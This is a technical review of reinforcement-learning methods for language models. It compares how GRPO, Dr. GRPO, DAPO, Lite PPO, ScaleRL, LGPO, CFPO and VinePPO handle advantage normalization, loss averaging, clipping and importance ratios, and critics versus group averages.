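*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this form to compare the three algorithms. With large groups, the undivided update follows the gradient of the pass rate, while the divided one follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. This function rises steeply near 0 and 1, so a small improvement at a pass rate of 1% counts about five times as much as an equal improvement at 50%. Division changes the training objective, but a developer who cares about rare successes might want that change.

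In its main test, the Singapore team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Response length rose with reward under both, but under GRPO it kept rising after the reward had begun to level off. On the evaluation benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. Dr. GRPO drops both divisions together, so these runs don't isolate the effect of removing the division by the standard deviation. The change in length more likely comes from removing the division by length.

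*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) retested Dr. GRPO against standard GRPO on a 1-billion-parameter model and found little difference. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, and two seeds of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The gap is about as large as the variation between seeds. Training lasted only 80 steps and every variant was still changing, so longer runs could differ more.

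The bound on right-or-wrong rewards helps explain such small effects, but graded rewards have no such bound. If seven responses score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, group normalization gives the eighth an advantage of 2.47, the same as it gives the only correct answer in a group of eight. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* warns that measurement noise can then decide the direction of a large update. Even so, in simulated control tasks with graded rewards, *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) found that dividing by the standard deviation changed mean scores by at most 0.003 in all but one setting, a pendulum task with short episodes where dividing did worse. In two of the tasks, most groups' standard deviations stayed within a factor of about three, so division rescaled those groups similarly.

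Division matters more when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, as with a bonus for diverse answers. For one such bonus, with four responses per prompt, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that the balance between two answers settles during training at 0.875 without division and 0.686 with it. A trained 9-billion-parameter model settled at 0.695.

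*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) identifies a distortion that occurs with or without division. When a trainer discards groups with identical rewards, a very hard prompt appears only if at least one response happened to succeed. If the prompt's true pass rate is 1%, a correct response should have a normalized advantage of about 9.9, but in a group of eight it gets 2.47. At a pass rate of 99%, a correct response gets 0.35 instead of 0.10. Although individual advantages are wrong, the average update without division still points in the right direction, because groups with identical rewards have zero advantage and would contribute no gradient even if the trainer kept them.

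### Averaging over tokens or responses

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then over responses. This sequence-level averaging gives every response the same total weight. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01, while each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token and favours short correct ones.

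The Singapore team found the same averaging in the PPO code of five open-source projects, some of which predates GRPO. One of the projects was Open-Reasoner-Zero, so the averaging may have contributed to its growing response lengths. Dr. GRPO avoids the problem by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the summed token losses by the total number of tokens in all responses to a prompt. If one response has 100 tokens and another has 900, sequence-level averaging weights them equally, while token-level averaging gives the longer one 90% of the weight. Yu and colleagues argued that with sequence-level averaging, the model learns too little from long, sound solutions and is penalized too weakly for long gibberish.

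In the Alibaba experiments, the 8-billion-parameter base model learned faster and reached higher peak accuracy with token-level averaging. The aligned model of the same size did better with sequence-level averaging on most training sets. The team suggested that aligned models already reason steadily and don't need equal weight for every token. The evidence for the base model is stronger, because the aligned models improved little overall.

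### The upper clipping bound and overlong responses

Clip-higher, which VAPO took from DAPO, raises the upper clipping bound and mainly affects rare tokens. With the bound at 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets no further upward gradient once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the bound, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Raising the bound to 1.28 lets the rare token reach 0.0128. The difference is small in one round, but after ten rounds at the limit the token would be at 0.118 instead of 0.062. Yu and colleagues kept the lower bound at 0.8 because reducing it could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens toward zero.

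The Alibaba team found that clip-higher improved aligned models and kept their token choices more varied. In base models, it had little effect on variety and sometimes lowered accuracy, and clipping took effect only about 0.3% of the time. The smaller aligned model did best with an upper clipping limit of 1.32, the highest value tested, and the larger one did best at 1.28. The team described a possible "scaling law" for small models, but a few settings on one small model are weak evidence for it.

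The number of updates per batch could explain why DAPO benefited from clip-higher on a base model. DAPO took 16 gradient steps on each batch, which lets the importance ratio move away from 1. The Alibaba configuration makes one pass over each batch and seems to take a single step, using responses from a slightly older policy, so clipping has much less effect.

Both teams also tested overlong filtering, which leaves responses that reach the length limit out of the loss. Without filtering, these responses usually count as wrong even if their reasoning was sound. In the Alibaba tests, filtering helped considerably with a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. At the higher limit, more of the cut-off responses were endless repetition, so penalizing them was reasonable. Filtering also reduced the share of endless repetition among the aligned model's cut-off responses.

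### Lite PPO

The Alibaba team combined the two techniques that had worked best on base models. Their recipe, Lite PPO, subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and averages the loss over tokens. It keeps PPO's ordinary clipped loss but, despite the name, has no critic. It differs from GRPO mainly in the divisor and in how it averages the loss.

The team compared Lite PPO with GRPO and DAPO on base models of both sizes. On the smaller model, Lite PPO kept improving while the other two peaked and then declined rapidly. It also outperformed them on the larger model with hard data. Like Lite PPO, DAPO uses token-level averaging, along with group normalization, clip-higher, a length penalty and a rule for replacing uninformative prompts. The results are good evidence that base models of these sizes don't need all of DAPO's techniques.

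The comparison is weaker evidence that Lite PPO is the better algorithm. The team chose its two techniques using the same base models and benchmarks as the final comparison, which gives Lite PPO an advantage. DAPO's developers tuned their recipe on a 32-billion-parameter model, and the Alibaba tests had already shown that one of its parts, clip-higher, could hurt small base models. The comparison also leaves out aligned models, for which the team's findings favour sequence-level averaging.

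### DAPO's cumulative ablation

Yu and colleagues tested the parts of their method by adding them to GRPO one after another. They trained Qwen2.5 32B and measured average accuracy over 32 attempts at the AIME 2024 problems. VAPO shares two of the parts and used the same base model and benchmark, so the last column repeats its leave-one-out drops for comparison.

| Part, in order of addition | Accuracy after adding it (%) | Gain in DAPO (points) | Drop when removed from VAPO (points) |
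|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 30 | – | – |
| Overlong filtering | 36 | 6 | – |
| Clip-higher | 38 | 2 | 14 |
| Soft overlong punishment | 41 | 3 | – |
| Token-level averaging | 42 | 1 | 7 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 | – |

Soft overlong punishment subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at 20,480. Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

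Dynamic sampling appears to be the most important part, but Yu and colleagues added it last, to a policy that already had the other four. A better policy solves more prompts on every attempt, so more of each batch would contribute nothing without dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling might have helped less if it had been added first. Overlong filtering was added first, when there was the most room for improvement. The table shows only one of the 120 possible orders for adding the five parts.

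Clip-higher and token-level averaging each look seven times more important in VAPO than in DAPO. VAPO has a critic, which could account for some of the difference, but the effect of a part also depends on whether it is added to a weak recipe or removed from a strong one. If clip-higher prevents a problem that appears only after long training, adding it to a version of GRPO that fails earlier for another reason helps little, while removing it from a strong recipe exposes the problem. The gains of one to three points are also too small to trust from single runs on 30 problems. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that token-level averaging gave a small gain, and kept it because it made training more stable and response lengths grow more healthily.

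### The final ceiling and the speed of reaching it

A part can make training faster without making the final model better, and a comparison at one point in training can't tell these apart. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated them by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ the pass rate at the start, and $A$ the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The team's recommended recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.92. By the formula, ScaleRL reaches 90% of its total gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000.

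The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on written reasoning, with 16 responses to each of 48 mathematics problems per update. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset. They first changed parts of a GRPO-like baseline in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best options into ScaleRL and reverted them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. From three repeats of ScaleRL, they estimated a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

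| Choice in ScaleRL | Effect when added to the baseline | Effect on the ceiling when reverted in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic in the output layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Within the margin of error |
| CISPO loss in place of DAPO's clipped loss | Much higher ceiling | Within the margin of error |
| Averaging over all tokens of a prompt's responses | Highest ceiling of three options | Within the margin of error |
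| Division by the batch's standard deviation | About the same as group division or none | Within the margin of error |
| Leaving out prompts with identical rewards | Higher ceiling | Within the margin of error |
| Continuous generation during training | Similar ceiling, reached much faster | Within the margin of error |

CISPO caps the importance ratio but never removes a token's gradient. Reverting to DAPO's loss left ScaleRL's ceiling about the same. When the team refitted all the curves with a common ceiling, the reversion reduced the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77. The other reversions also mainly affected efficiency.

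The two columns disagree because the parts overlap. As in Hugging Face's RLOO trainer, rounding differences between generation and training disturb the importance ratio, which strongly affects a loss that clips on that ratio. Higher precision reduces the differences, and CISPO is less sensitive to them. Either one may be enough, which would explain why reverting just one does little harm, while the original baseline, which had neither, was badly affected. Khatri and colleagues therefore kept parts that looked redundant. On a larger mixture-of-experts model, the 32-bit output layer still helped within the full recipe.

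The ceilings in the first column are also less certain. A run with ScaleRL's curve would have made only about 65% of its gain by 3,500 GPU-hours, around when the baseline became unstable, so the fits behind those ceilings extrapolate much further. In the longer runs, the fit up to 8,000 GPU-hours predicted the rest of the curve well, but little of the gain remained by then.

ScaleRL makes the same two choices as Lite PPO (a group mean with a batch standard deviation, and token-level averaging), but the divisor mattered much less in its experiments. All three kinds of normalization performed similarly, and the team chose the batch version because it was marginally better and theoretically sound. The findings on averaging also differ. Khatri and colleagues preferred DAPO's token-level version even though they started from a fine-tuned model, but its advantage disappeared within ScaleRL.

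They found that raising the upper clipping bound in DAPO's loss raised the ceiling itself until the bound passed an optimal range, after which the ceiling fell. Developers who use a clipped loss therefore have reason to tune this bound. CISPO, by contrast, gave nearly the same results over a wide range of caps.

Increasing scale raised ScaleRL's ceiling more clearly than any of the reversions lowered it. Extending the generation limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645, and so did increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 responses. Both changes slowed early progress, with midpoints above 10,000 GPU-hours, so a comparison of short runs would have favoured the settings with the lower ceiling.

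## Removing clipping and the importance ratio

ScaleRL's CISPO loss changes how clipping works but keeps the importance ratio. Other teams have removed clipping or the ratio, with effects ranging from none visible to a complete collapse of training. The results differ partly because PPO uses the ratio for two purposes, and an experiment can remove either one without the other.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separate the two jobs by writing out the gradient that a single token contributes:

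$$\nabla L_t = m_t\, \rho_t\, \hat A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The factor $\rho_t$ is the correction for responses that came from an older policy. The factor $m_t$ is clipping. It is 0 once the ratio has left the band in the direction that the advantage favours, and 1 otherwise. To remove only the correction, a trainer sets $\rho_t$ to 1 in this product but still uses the real ratio to decide which tokens to clip. To remove only clipping, it sets $m_t$ to 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the weight on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ changes as follows:

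| Advantage | Ratio | Full update | Without correction | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

In the last row, a token with a negative advantage has become three times as likely. Clipping does not apply because the policy has moved in the wrong direction, so the importance ratio can multiply the token's gradient without limit.

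Removing the importance ratio biases the gradient. The bias is zero when every ratio is 1 and grows as the responses get older. Removing the ratio also reduces noise, because the variance of the gradient depends on the ratio's square.

### Removing each factor on Countdown

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They used GRPO without a KL penalty. They split each batch of 128 prompts in half and took one gradient step on each half, so the importance-ratio correction and clipping could only affect the second step.

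Over 300 training steps, removing the importance-ratio correction barely affected stability and made learning slightly worse. Removing clipping made training unstable. The correction was also unnecessary in DAPO and in GSPO, a GRPO variant that uses one ratio for the whole response.

Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, behaved differently. Its final reward was 0.74 with both the correction and clipping, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Dr. GRPO needs clipping less because it takes smaller steps. GRPO's division does enlarge every advantage when rewards are 1 or 0, but the team used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size, which would cancel most of a uniform increase. It would not cancel the extra weight that the division gives to very easy and very hard prompts, so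 that extra weight may be the better explanation.

The team also tested an objective without clipping or the importance ratio, modelled on GPG. Training collapsed after 120 to 180 steps in both runs, although a strong enough KL penalty stabilized it. The GPG paper had reported success without either component, so the collapse depends on the setting.

### Collapse with one update per batch

With only one gradient step per batch, clipping never takes effect. In this setting, GRPO improved at first, then collapsed within 800 steps after drifting far from the reference model. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on mathematics with one update per batch, also deteriorated sharply late in training.

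This seems to contradict Open-Reasoner-Zero and the Tülu 2 pilot runs, which did better with fresh responses than with several steps on the same batch. Both recipes had a critic, and the Tülu runs also had a much stronger KL penalty. Fresh responses avoid the errors from stale data, but they don't prevent a long series of harmful steps.

The collapse came later than in the unclipped run with two updates per batch, possibly because stale responses speed up collapse. But the two runs also took different numbers of gradient steps per batch, so counting batches exaggerates the difference. If a training step means one batch, 300 steps with two updates each are 600 gradient steps.

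### A gate based on likelihood

The team's replacement, likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), uses neither the correction nor ratio-based clipping. It drops a response from the update if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) > -0.15$$

which means that the geometric average of its token probabilities is above 0.86. The reasoning is that the same change in probability disturbs a confident policy more. Moving a token's probability by 0.01 changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.0002 if the token started at 0.5, and about 0.0026 if it started at 0.98.

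LGPO remained stable with one update per batch. In the ordinary setting, it performed about as well as GRPO. After training on mathematics with four updates per batch, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0 over four benchmarks with LGPO and 25.5 with GRPO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 34.0 with LGPO and 33.0 with GRPO.

The time saving comes from not recomputing the old policy's probabilities. An epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, which Zhang and colleagues call an 18% speedup (about 15% less time). A trainer that reuses the probabilities recorded during generation would save less.

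In further tests, dropping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Gating only the confident responses with positive advantages also led to collapse, though not necessarily as quickly. On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of all tokens. About half of these had zero advantage and would have contributed nothing, 45% had negative advantages, and only 6% had positive ones. The gate therefore mainly prevents training from penalizing failed responses in which the policy was confident, and many tokens in those responses may be sound.

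The gate is sensitive to its threshold. Looser thresholds made training collapse early, while stricter ones limited the reward and eventually made training unstable too. The same threshold worked for both models and both tasks, but the larger model had only 3 billion parameters.

### Replacing clipping with a penalty

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, keep the ratio and put a quadratic penalty in place of clipping:

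$$L_t = \rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\epsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

CFPO replaces clipping rather than simply removing it. For an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the slope of its objective with respect to the ratio is 1 at a ratio of 1, 0.5 at 1.1, 0 at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. CFPO therefore weakens updates inside the clipping range, and it pulls back a token that has gone past the edge, whereas clipping would only stop pushing it. With one update per batch, CFPO has the same gradient as GRPO.

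The team trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 math problems without a KL penalty and varied the number of passes over each batch of responses. The table gives the instruction-tuned models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model and method | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 58.0 | 54.4 | 37.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.5 billion, CFPO | 54.4 | 53.4 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
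| 3 billion, GRPO | 65.6 | 61.2 | 45.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 billion, CFPO | 65.8 | 67.4 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 75.0 | 77.4 | 76.4 | 8.0 |
| 7 billion, CFPO | 75.8 | 77.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |

At two or four passes, the methods differ little. At 16 passes, GRPO fails at every model size even with clipping on, so clipping alone does not prevent failure when data is reused heavily. CFPO can also do badly at 16 passes, and it fell to 20.6% when training started from the 7-billion-parameter base model. The larger models may have lasted longer before failing under GRPO because their learning rate was a third of that used for the smaller ones.

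A learning rate that low might also have stabilized the smaller GRPO models. The team used the same settings for both methods, and CFPO's reward rose more slowly, so some of its stability may come from weaker updates. The slower learning also lowered CFPO's score on the grade-school math test GSM8K, where the 7-billion-parameter base model reached 59.6% after two passes, compared with 69.9% for GRPO. The team also found that CFPO models more often left answers incomplete or switched language.

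In a second training library, Çağatan and colleagues separated two ways of getting more updates from a batch. Splitting the batch into as many as eight minibatches did not cause collapse by itself, but making about eight passes over the same responses did. The effects added up, so GRPO could tolerate four passes but collapse if the batch was also split more finely. This may explain why GRPO survived 8 and 16 updates per batch in the Countdown experiments, which seem to have used each response only once. Its final reward still fell from 0.72 with 8 updates to 0.66 with 16, while LGPO reached 0.76 with either number.

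For preference training, the team started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and used RLOO's advantages with either the clipped loss or the penalty.

| Benchmark | Before training | RLOO with clipping | RLOO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat), raw win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
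| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general benchmarks | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

With clipping, responses grew longer as the reward rose. With the penalty, response length stayed steady, which is consistent with the higher length-controlled score, and the model lost less of its earlier ability. These are advantages for someone using the library's default settings, but they don't show that clipping itself causes long answers, because a clipped run with a smaller learning rate might also have drifted less.

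### Large ratios in tool-using agents

Clipping also failed to contain the updates in longer tasks. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO to answer questions over several turns using a search tool. They split the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla J_{\text{PPO}} = \nabla J_{\text{unclipped}} - C$$

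Here $C$, which Li and colleagues call the clipping bias, is the combined gradient of the tokens that clipping removes. Its size rose with that of the PPO gradient and fluctuated more late in training. The run used clipping throughout, so we can't tell from this correlation whether clipping did harm. The team interprets a large $C$ as a sign that the batch no longer matches the policy.

In the failed run, the PPO gradient exploded even though it excludes clipped tokens. Some importance ratios were extremely large, and clipping does not limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative (last row of the first table). Tokens with large ratios and negative advantages could explain much of the explosion, although the critic's advantages had also become erratic shortly before it.

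The team's first remedy gives all the tokens in a turn the same ratio, the geometric mean of their separate ratios. In a 100-token turn where one token has a ratio of 20 and the others have a ratio of 1, the shared ratio is 1.03. Sharing the ratio reduced the size of the gradient by several orders of magnitude, but occasional spikes remained. The team then also divided each update by the size of $C$ whenever that size exceeded 1, which prevented collapse. A simpler way to remove extreme weights would be to delete the correction and keep clipping, as Zhang and colleagues did successfully on a much shorter task.

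### Clipping and random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) suggests that clipping can produce apparent learning by itself. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and giving each response a random reward of 0 or 1 raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

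A random advantage is unrelated to the response, so without clipping the gradient averages to zero. Shao and colleagues left the cause of the improvement open in the first version of their paper, and attributed it to clipping in the revised abstract (February 2026). On this account, the upper bound restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Clip-higher is meant to reduce this imbalance between rare and common tokens.

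For Qwen2.5-Math, that habit was writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. The share of responses with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, 60.9% of responses with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. If those two rates had stayed the same, increasing the share with code from 65% to 90% would have raised accuracy by about 8 points, and increasing it to 100% would have raised accuracy by 11.5. More frequent code therefore explains at most about half of the improvement, unless switching to code helped most on problems that are well suited to it.

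According to an online summary, *Spurious Rewards* found that random rewards produced the gain of about 21 points when clipping was on. It then removed the effect of clipping, either by disabling it or by keeping the current and old policies identical. In both cases it found no reliable improvement, and results varied from seed to seed.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used the same training settings and got nearly the opposite result. Across several runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes, and concluded that clipping is too weak to provide a learning signal.

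That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares average sizes and ignores direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part is noise that pushes in a different direction at each update. Its total grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total of a consistent push grows in proportion to the number of updates. At a ratio of exactly 17, a push that always pointed the same way would equal the accumulated noise after 17², or about 290, updates.

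Chen and colleagues also saw random rewards help a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, so the effect is not unique to Qwen2.5-Math. They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards mislabel fewer of their responses in harmful ways. By their formula, if $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, the correct responses lose $n(G-n)/G$ of advantage on average. This equals the total advantage they would have received from true rewards, so the average signal left over is zero for any model, strong or weak. The formula may therefore explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve.

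A third possibility is that the test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiable rewards, reports that the model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review describes the cause as unresolved because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. The prompt alone could matter a great deal, since Shao and colleagues found that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise the model's accuracy before training.

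### Why the 2024 runs did not need clipping

Ahmadian and colleagues found in 2024 that clipping acted on less than 5% of their updates and that removing it made no meaningful difference. Both teams took two updates per batch, so that number does not explain the contrast with the Countdown result.

| Experiment | Updates per batch | Advantage | KL penalty | Result without active clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
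| Ahmadian and colleagues | 2 | From a critic | Yes | About the same reward |
| Zhang and colleagues, Dr. GRPO | 2 | Group mean subtracted | No | About the same reward after 300 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO | 2 | Also divided by group standard deviation | No | Unstable within 300 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO | 1 | Also divided by group standard deviation | No | Collapse within 800 steps |

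Advantage scaling is the best-supported explanation, since the two Countdown runs with two updates differ only in whether the advantage is divided. The KL penalty could also explain the difference, because a strong penalty kept the GPG-style objective from failing and the 2024 chat runs used a penalty throughout. Those chat runs also had short responses and a learned reward model, and no experiment varies these factors one at a time.

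A low clipping rate is poor evidence that clipping is unnecessary, because it only means that the policy moves slowly while clipping is on. In the GRPO runs of Çağatan and colleagues, the rate rose sharply shortly before training became unstable. An average over a stable run would not show such a rise.

Training length can reverse the conclusion about removing clipping. When Chen and colleagues trained the distilled Llama model without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply.

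## Critic or group average across batch sizes and task lengths

PPO's critic and GRPO's group average both estimate how well a response is likely to do. The group average gives one estimate per prompt, while the critic gives a new one at every token. The critic takes extra memory, which is worthwhile only if the estimates it makes during the response are reasonably accurate. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) compared those estimates with the policy's actual chances of success and found that they barely distinguished good next steps from bad ones.

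### Measuring the critic on partial solutions

The team fine-tuned DeepSeekMath 7B, an open mathematics model, on competition problems from the MATH dataset and then trained it with PPO. They split its solutions into reasoning steps and had the policy complete each partial solution 256 times. The share of correct completions approximates what a perfect critic would predict, with a standard error of at most 0.03.

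Early in training, few of the critic's predictions came within 0.05 of that share, but about 65% eventually did. The team also generated five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better. Its errors also grew toward the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorized typical openings and could not generalize to the more varied steps that follow.

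Explained variance, the usual measure of a critic's quality, is the share of the variation in values that the critic's predictions account for. It ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, which did not indicate a problem. But a critic can score well on this measure and still rank steps badly. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and a single step moves the chance of success up or down by 5 points. A critic that recognizes only prompt difficulty explains 0.16/(0.16 + 0.0025), or 98%, of the variance, but it cannot rank two steps on the same prompt. A group average also captures prompt difficulty, so such a critic adds little to it.

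### Replacing predictions with fresh rollouts

VinePPO keeps PPO's policy update but has no critic. At the start of each reasoning step, the policy generates nine extra completions, or rollouts, and their average reward serves as the value at that point. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and all tokens in the step share that advantage.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find g(4), given f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The model starts to compute f(4) instead of solving f(x) = 4 for x. That step gets an advantage of −0.6. The steps that follow from it get zero, because the solution had already failed.

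VinePPO scored higher than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and the easier GSM8K. Each training step took longer, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

| Model | Seconds per step, PPO | Seconds per step, VinePPO | Reduction in steps | Reported reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9-fold | 3.0-fold |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8-fold | 1.51-fold |

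The figures agree for the larger model, since 2.8 × 312/583 is 1.5. For the smaller model, 9 × 80/380 is only 1.9, so the reported factor of 3.0 looks too high unless VinePPO's early steps were faster than its average.

VinePPO's lead over GRPO and RLOO is harder to interpret. Every reinforcement learning method trained on 64 responses per question, but VinePPO also generated extra completions, and the timings cover only PPO and VinePPO. GRPO might have narrowed the gap if it had used the same generation time for larger groups.

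VinePPO and the PPO baseline also differ in how noisy their advantages are. The team searched λ values between 0.95 and 1 and ran PPO at λ = 1, where each advantage includes the randomness of every later token. VinePPO subtracts one average from another, which removes most of that noise. Bootstrapping from a critic is also meant to reduce noise, but VinePPO's averages do so without adding bias.

VinePPO needs much more compute for long responses. If steps have a fixed length, a response ten times as long has ten times as many starting points, and the completions from each are about ten times as long, so the number of extra tokens grows about a hundredfold. The VinePPO tests stopped at 1,024 tokens per response, far fewer than reasoning models and agents write.

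### Alignment and noise scale

For long tasks, the practical choice is still between a critic and a group average. *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, from a team at Scale AI, compared the two in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same policy loss, which drops tokens whose importance ratio falls outside 0.5 to 5. In this study, "PPO" therefore means advantages from a critic, without PPO's usual clipping, and "GRPO" means advantages from a group average.

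The team's explanation starts from the true policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises expected reward fastest. Each batch gives only an estimate of this gradient, and two numbers describe how good the estimate is. Alignment, $c$, is the cosine of the angle between the true gradient and the average of the estimate over infinitely many batches. A value of 1 means the estimate points in the right direction on average, and bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers $c$. Noise scale, $\nu$, is the variance of the gradient from a single response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient.

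Averaging over $B$ responses divides the variance by $B$, so the squared length of a batch gradient is on average $1 + \nu/B$ times that of the mean gradient. Noise adds nothing on average to the component along the true gradient. The expected cosine between a batch gradient and the true one is therefore approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. If PPO has the lower noise scale and GRPO the better alignment, PPO can lead at small batches and GRPO at large ones. Let $q$ be the square of PPO's alignment divided by the square of GRPO's. Setting the two expected cosines equal gives the crossover:

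$$B^* = \frac{q\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - q}$$

In an invented example, suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000, while a PPO variant that relies heavily on its critic has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 200. The crossover is then (0.64 × 1,000 − 200)/(1 − 0.64), or about 1,220 responses. For a second PPO variant that relies only lightly on its critic, with an alignment of 0.98 and a noise scale of 600, the crossover is about 9,100 responses. The table gives the expected cosines for this example.

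| Responses per update | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,384 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Task length affects the crossover batch size through the noise scale. The team proves that when the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain policy gradient is at most proportional to the number of actions. If both noise scales double, the crossover batch size doubles.

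### PPO's lead at small batches

The mathematics runs trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The terminal runs trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to complete tasks by typing commands, over as many as 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. PPO used the length-adaptive λ from VAPO, in which a higher α means less reliance on the critic. At the first token of a long response, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00005 when α is 0.1, 0.14 when α is 0.5, and 0.51 when α is 1.5.

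Scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks or two terminal benchmarks, in percent.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
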